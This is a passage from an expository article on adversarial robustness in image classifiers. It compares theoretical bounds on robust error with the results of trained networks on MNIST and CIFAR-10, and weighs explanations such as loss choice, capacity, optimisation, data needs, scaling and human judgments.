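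On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the bound is positive at those budgets, but on CIFAR-10 it stays at zero until about 4.0, so training on CIFAR-10 fails over a wide range of budgets at which an error-free classifier exists. Bhagoji and colleagues suggested that too many perturbed images lie close to the boundary at these budgets. On CIFAR-10, this can only be true of the boundary the network learns, because the closest cat and horse images are about 8 apart, and a boundary halfway between the classes would leave every image about 4 or more from it.

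Training did better against ℓ∞ attackers, working up to a budget of 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the defences of the time had shown robustness only up to about 0.1, half the budget at which the bound rises above zero.

In 2021 Bhagoji and colleagues repeated the comparison for cross-entropy. On Fashion-MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 4.6, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a loss of 0.349 on its training images, while the lowest achievable loss was 0.305. The gap in error rate was much larger.

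Dai and colleagues extended the comparison to more classes in 2023. They trained a WideResNet on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network when an attack changes its answer. The network's error stayed near 60%, compared with 67% for random guessing, at an attack budget where the bound is close to zero.

They also looked up the best certified networks for all ten classes, meaning those with the lowest error that a verifier could prove:

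| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Certified error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | close to 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0 |

Certified error includes every image that the verifier cannot settle, so the true error may be lower. But Dai and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained ten-class networks, and the networks' error rates under attack were far above even the Caro–Wei upper bound on R*_ε. Some hard classifier attains that upper bound, so the gap does not come from comparing single-label networks with an ideal soft classifier.

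Dai and colleagues conclude that trained networks fall further short of the bound as the number of classes grows. Part of this widening gap is arithmetic, because a network that learns nothing has an error of 50% with two classes and 67% with three.

### The record in 2026

Progress on the standard benchmark has been slow. In July 2026 Bunzel listed 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, none of them published after 2024. They correctly classified 53.44% of attacked test images on average. The best, a WideResNet using the MeanSparse method, reached 75.28%. The record had been 71.07% before Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024.

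The bound at this budget is zero for all ten classes, so conflicts between training images explain none of the best model's 24.72% error. However, the leaderboard uses test images, so this error includes both failures to fit the training data and failures to generalise.

### The surrogate loss

The mismatch between training on cross-entropy and evaluating on errors cannot be the main cause of the gap at the benchmark budgets, because where the bound is zero, a network whose worst-case cross-entropy approached zero would also have an error approaching zero.

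At larger budgets, the best prediction for many points is near 50–50, so a network can come close to the lowest possible cross-entropy, the surrogate loss, and still make many avoidable errors. This fits the wide gap in error rate on Fashion-MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues argue that the surrogate loss is not the only cause, since their networks also failed to reach the lowest cross-entropy.

Changing the loss has brought small gains. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* tests a loss whose guarantees cover restricted families of classifiers, such as neural networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet trained with this loss reached 55.79% accuracy against AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. The same architecture trained with TRADES reached 55.19%. Against a weaker attack, the gain was 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100, with a larger network, the gain against AutoAttack was 1.1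 points.

### Larger networks

Perhaps the networks are too small to represent a good robust classifier. In 2021 Bhagoji and colleagues trained three ResNets on Fashion-MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 5.0, where the lowest achievable cross-entropy is 0.401:

| Network | Loss on training images under attack |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.451 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.387 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.422 |

The largest network did worse than the middle one, so size alone did not help. The middle network's measured loss is also too low, because no classifier can have a worst-case loss below 0.401 on these images. The attack must have missed the worst perturbation for some of them, probably because AutoAttack looks for misclassifications rather than the highest loss. The other measured losses may therefore be too low, including the 0.349 at a budget of 4.6, and the real gaps may be larger than reported.

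Dai and colleagues compared three WideResNets of different sizes on the three-class CIFAR-10 task. The larger networks had lower training error at a budget of 1, the smallest budget tested, but this advantage mostly disappeared at larger budgets.

A network of ordinary size can in fact reach the bound on the training images. When no images conflict, giving each input the label of the nearest training image makes no errors under attack. For an ℓ2 attacker, this lookup is a simple neural network. Since

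|x − x_i|² = |x|² − 2(x·x_i − ½|x_i|²),

the training image x_i nearest to x is the one with the largest value of x·x_i − ½|x_i|². A linear layer with one output for each of the 50,000 training images, followed by a maximum within each class, computes the lookup exactly. It has about 154 million weights, while a leading robust WideResNet from 2023 has 267 million. Its training error is zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, where the certified networks err on 60% and 80% of test images.

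Yang and colleagues also trained small proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of their image datasets. The two results do not show that a WideResNet can represent such a classifier, but they make it unlikely that a general lack of capacity explains the gap.

### Training that ends up worse than guessing

The clearest evidence of an optimisation problem comes from a side experiment in the 2021 paper. Bhagoji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, changing only the activation function, the simple nonlinear function applied between layers:

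| Activation function | Training loss under attack | Test loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.106 | 0.236 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.103 | 0.348 |
| SELU | 0.704 | 0.706 |
| ELU | 1.056 | 1.060 |
| Tanh | 13.0 | 13.1 |

With two classes, a network that always answers 50–50 has a loss of 0.693. Any of these networks would give that answer if the weights of its last layer were zero. The last three had higher losses, so training failed to find a solution that was available. The first two came much closer to the lowest achievable loss, which is about zero at this budget, but did not reach it. Bhagoji and colleagues tried more than 15 activation functions on Fashion-MNIST and found none that significantly improved on ReLU.

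Dai and colleagues saw a similar collapse on CIFAR-10. At larger budgets, their three-class networks did no better than random guessing, although the bound was far below their error.

The choice of training method has no consistent effect. In 2021, ordinary adversarial training beat TRADES at large budgets on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, reversing earlier results at small budgets. In 2023, Dai and colleagues found that TRADES did better on three-class MNIST and that neither method could fit CIFAR-10 at the budgets they tried.

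Dai and colleagues also tested whether images that even the best classifier sometimes gets wrong disrupt training. They identified these images by solving the linear program for the bound, dropped them, and trained on the rest. At a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, the error over all the training images was 64%, compared with 57% when they kept everything. Few CIFAR-10 images conflict at this budget if the task is the three-class one, so there was probably little to remove. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the network could not fit the remaining images.

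### Soft labels from the optimal solution

Besides the bound, solving the cross-entropy program gives q for every training image, the probability of the correct label that the best classifier maintains under attack. In 2021 Bhagoji and colleagues used these values as soft labels, which train the network on a probability for each class instead of a single class.

Used directly, the optimal values can mislead a network. In the example of six points on a line, the best classifier gives the correct label of the point 0.5 a probability of only 1/3, and a network trained on that target would learn that the point probably belongs to the other class. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore clipped the targets, setting a minimum probability for the correct class. On Fashion-MNIST, the cross-entropy under attack was:

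| Budget and images | Ordinary labels | Clipped soft labels | Lowest achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 4.6, training images | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.305 |
| ε = 4.6, test images | 0.348 | 0.331 | not computed |
| ε = 5.0, training images | 0.451 | 0.419 | 0.401 |
| ε = 5.0, test images | 0.451 | 0.420 | not computed |

Soft labels closed about half of the measured gap at a budget of 4.6 and nearly two thirds of it at 5.0. They also lowered the error rate on MNIST over a range of budgets.

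The method doesn't help at the benchmark budgets because no images conflict there. Every q is therefore 1, and the soft labels are the same as the ordinary labels.

The table also shows almost no difference between training and test loss. At these large budgets, the network struggles to fit even the training data, but whatever it does learn carries over to new images. On CIFAR-10 at small budgets, the network instead fits the training images and does poorly on new ones. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, Bhagoji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 whose training loss under attack went to zero, matching the bound, for both adversarial training and TRADES. On test images, however, the loss was about 1 and the accuracy under attack was just above 50%. If this was a two-class task, like the others in the paper, the network did little or no better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 and an accuracy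 of 50%. At a budget of 2.0, test accuracy fell below 50%.

### What a bound of zero leaves out

The lookup illustrates the main objection to treating the gap as a measure of poor training. A bound of zero shows only that training images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, not that some rule learnable from them is also robust on new images. On CIFAR-10, the lookup mislabels more than half of new photographs even without an attack, because photographs with similar pixels can show different things.

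The separation between classes is also smaller than some summaries suggest. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between images of different classes as 7.4 times the usual ℓ∞ budget on MNIST, 6.8 times on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 times on SVHN. The attacker can move both images, so the budget should be compared with half that distance, r, which is between 1.5 and 3.7 times the budget on these datasets. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) also defines r as half the distance, but puts it at three to seven times the budget, which is the range for the full distance 2r.

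Bhagoji and colleagues noted in 2021 that the classifier that attains the bound may not generalise well, because the bound describes the sample and not the distribution behind it. They argue, as Dai and colleagues do for many classes, that generalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because networks miss the bound even on the images they were trained on. This happens on Fashion-MNIST at large budgets and on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 1.5 and above. But the argument does not apply to the ResNet-18 that fitted CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1.0, which is above the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

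Knowing the population optimum would not answer the objection either. The authors of *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) prove a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of distributions with three properties:

- For every distribution in the family, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy, so the population optimum is zero.
- One learning algorithm finds, from a sample of any of these distributions, a linear classifier with 100% accuracy on unattacked test data.
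- Every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% on average over the family.

The construction encodes the label twice in each input. The sign of one feature gives the label, which makes ordinary learning trivial, but the attacker can flip that sign. The other features are too large for the attacker to flip their signs, and those signs determine the label through a function that differs from one distribution to the next. A robust classifier has to know that function, and a training sample reveals it only at the inputs in the sample. With 30 such features there are about a billion sign patterns. If the function is arbitrary, a million examples reveal its value on about 0.1% of the patterns. A learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is about 50.05%.

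Photographs are surely less contrived than this example, and the paper cites human vision as evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists for them. The theorem shows that such a classifier is not guaranteed to be learnable, even when it exists and ordinary learning is easy.

### How many examples robustness takes

For Gaussian classes, the cost of robustness in data can be worked out exactly. In a 2019 result, Bhagoji and colleagues considered two equally likely classes with means μ and −μ and independent noise of variance 1 in each of d features. The learner does not know μ. It knows only that each component of μ was drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/m, and it receives n labelled examples. The best learner works as follows:

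1. Reverse the sign of every example from the second class, so that all n examples are scattered around μ. Add them up and divide by m + n. The result, μ̂, is the best estimate of μ.
2. Treat a new input as a draw from one of two Gaussians with means μ̂ and −μ̂. This is the problem with known means, which has an exact solution.
3. Split μ̂ into the part that the attacker can erase and a remainder of length α, and use the linear classifier for that remainder. Its error is Q(α).

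The lowest expected error any learner can achieve is the average of Q(α) over the possible estimates of μ, whose components each have variance n/(m(m + n)). The published proof omits the uncertainty about μ that remains after n examples. This uncertainty multiplies the noise variance by 1 + 1/(m + n), a negligible increase when m + n is large.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, m is 100 and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The typical feature then has a mean of about 0.1, twice as much as the attacker can shift it.

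| Labelled examples | Lowest error without attack | Lowest error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 11% |
| 50 | below 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 0.01% |
| unlimited | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Ten examples are enough for ordinary classification but give almost no protection against the attacker. The means estimated from them are typically only 0.03, so the attacker can completely erase about 90% of these estimates. The population optimum is practically zero throughout. The sample bound is too, because random points in 10,000 dimensions are much too far apart to conflict. The 30% therefore can't be predicted from either number.

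The 2019 result sharpens a bound that Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues published in 2018. Their bound counts only the cases in which the attacker can erase every estimated mean. In the case with ten examples, about 970 of the 10,000 estimated means exceed the budget, so the older bound is practically zero, while the exact answer is 30%. When m is proportional to √d, Schmidt and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed lies between a multiple of ε²d/log d and a multiple of ε²d. Bhagoji and colleagues report that their exact formula closes this gap. In the table, ε²d is 25, and the error under attack begins to fall sharply at roughly that many examples.

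### More data and more computing power

Photographs are not Gaussian, but more data does improve robustness on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues measured by how much. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law,

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

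The fit suggested that earlier record-holders were too large for the amount of data they had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images, with the same computing power as the earlier 267-million-parameter network. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, about one percentage point higher. Their record of 73.71% came from a larger network trained on up to 300 million different synthetic images, which took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

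If the law is extrapolated to perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing power, accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate at 3,000 years on 25,000 specialised processors. The extrapolation spans nine orders of magnitude, so its details deserve little confidence, but it does suggest that scaling up WideResNets trained with TRADES will not close the gap.

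### Regions that fill the space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation for why networks are fragile. For each class, they consider the region of inputs that a network assigns to that class with probability above 90%. To sample this region, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the probability. They estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over.

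For an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10, sampled images that the network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. Real images of one class spread over about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by another. Almost any image is therefore near a region that the network confidently assigns to some other class, even though most of that region looks like noise to people. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. But even the most robust networks had regions far larger than those of real images, and their samples began to resemble the right object only in the few classes with the lowest-dimensional regions.

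The correlation is informative, but the argument that it is causal is weaker. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, Salvatore and colleagues find that raising its dimension to the maximum reduces the average squared distance from a random point to the region from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, while an ℓ∞ attacker at the standard budget of 8/255 can move an image an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74, so the model does not explain attacks at that budget. Low-dimensional regions also cannot be necessary for robustness on a given set of images, because the lookup assigns every point of the space, including noise, to some class and still makes no errors under attack on the training images. The hypothesis may still hold for classifiers that also have to generalise.

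### What people make of the same images

If people also misclassify some attacked images, a network that classifies images as people do will miss the bound too. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network and showed them to three members of their team and to OpenAI's GPT-4. The three people were right about 64% of the time, roughly 25 points less than on the same images before the attack, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time.

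If people got the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the scaling law flattens out. But the attack targeted the network, so the human figure does not show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. It is also based on three raters who knew the purpose of the study.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. Of the 2,629 images the network misclassified, 727 (28%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between them is still about 17 points.

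Such images are compatible with a bound of zero, because the lookup returns the original label even when an attacked dog looks like a cat to everyone. But they cast some doubt on whether the population optimum is zero. If an attacked dog could pass for a real photograph of a cat, then dogs and cats conflict somewhere in the distribution, even though no two training images conflict.
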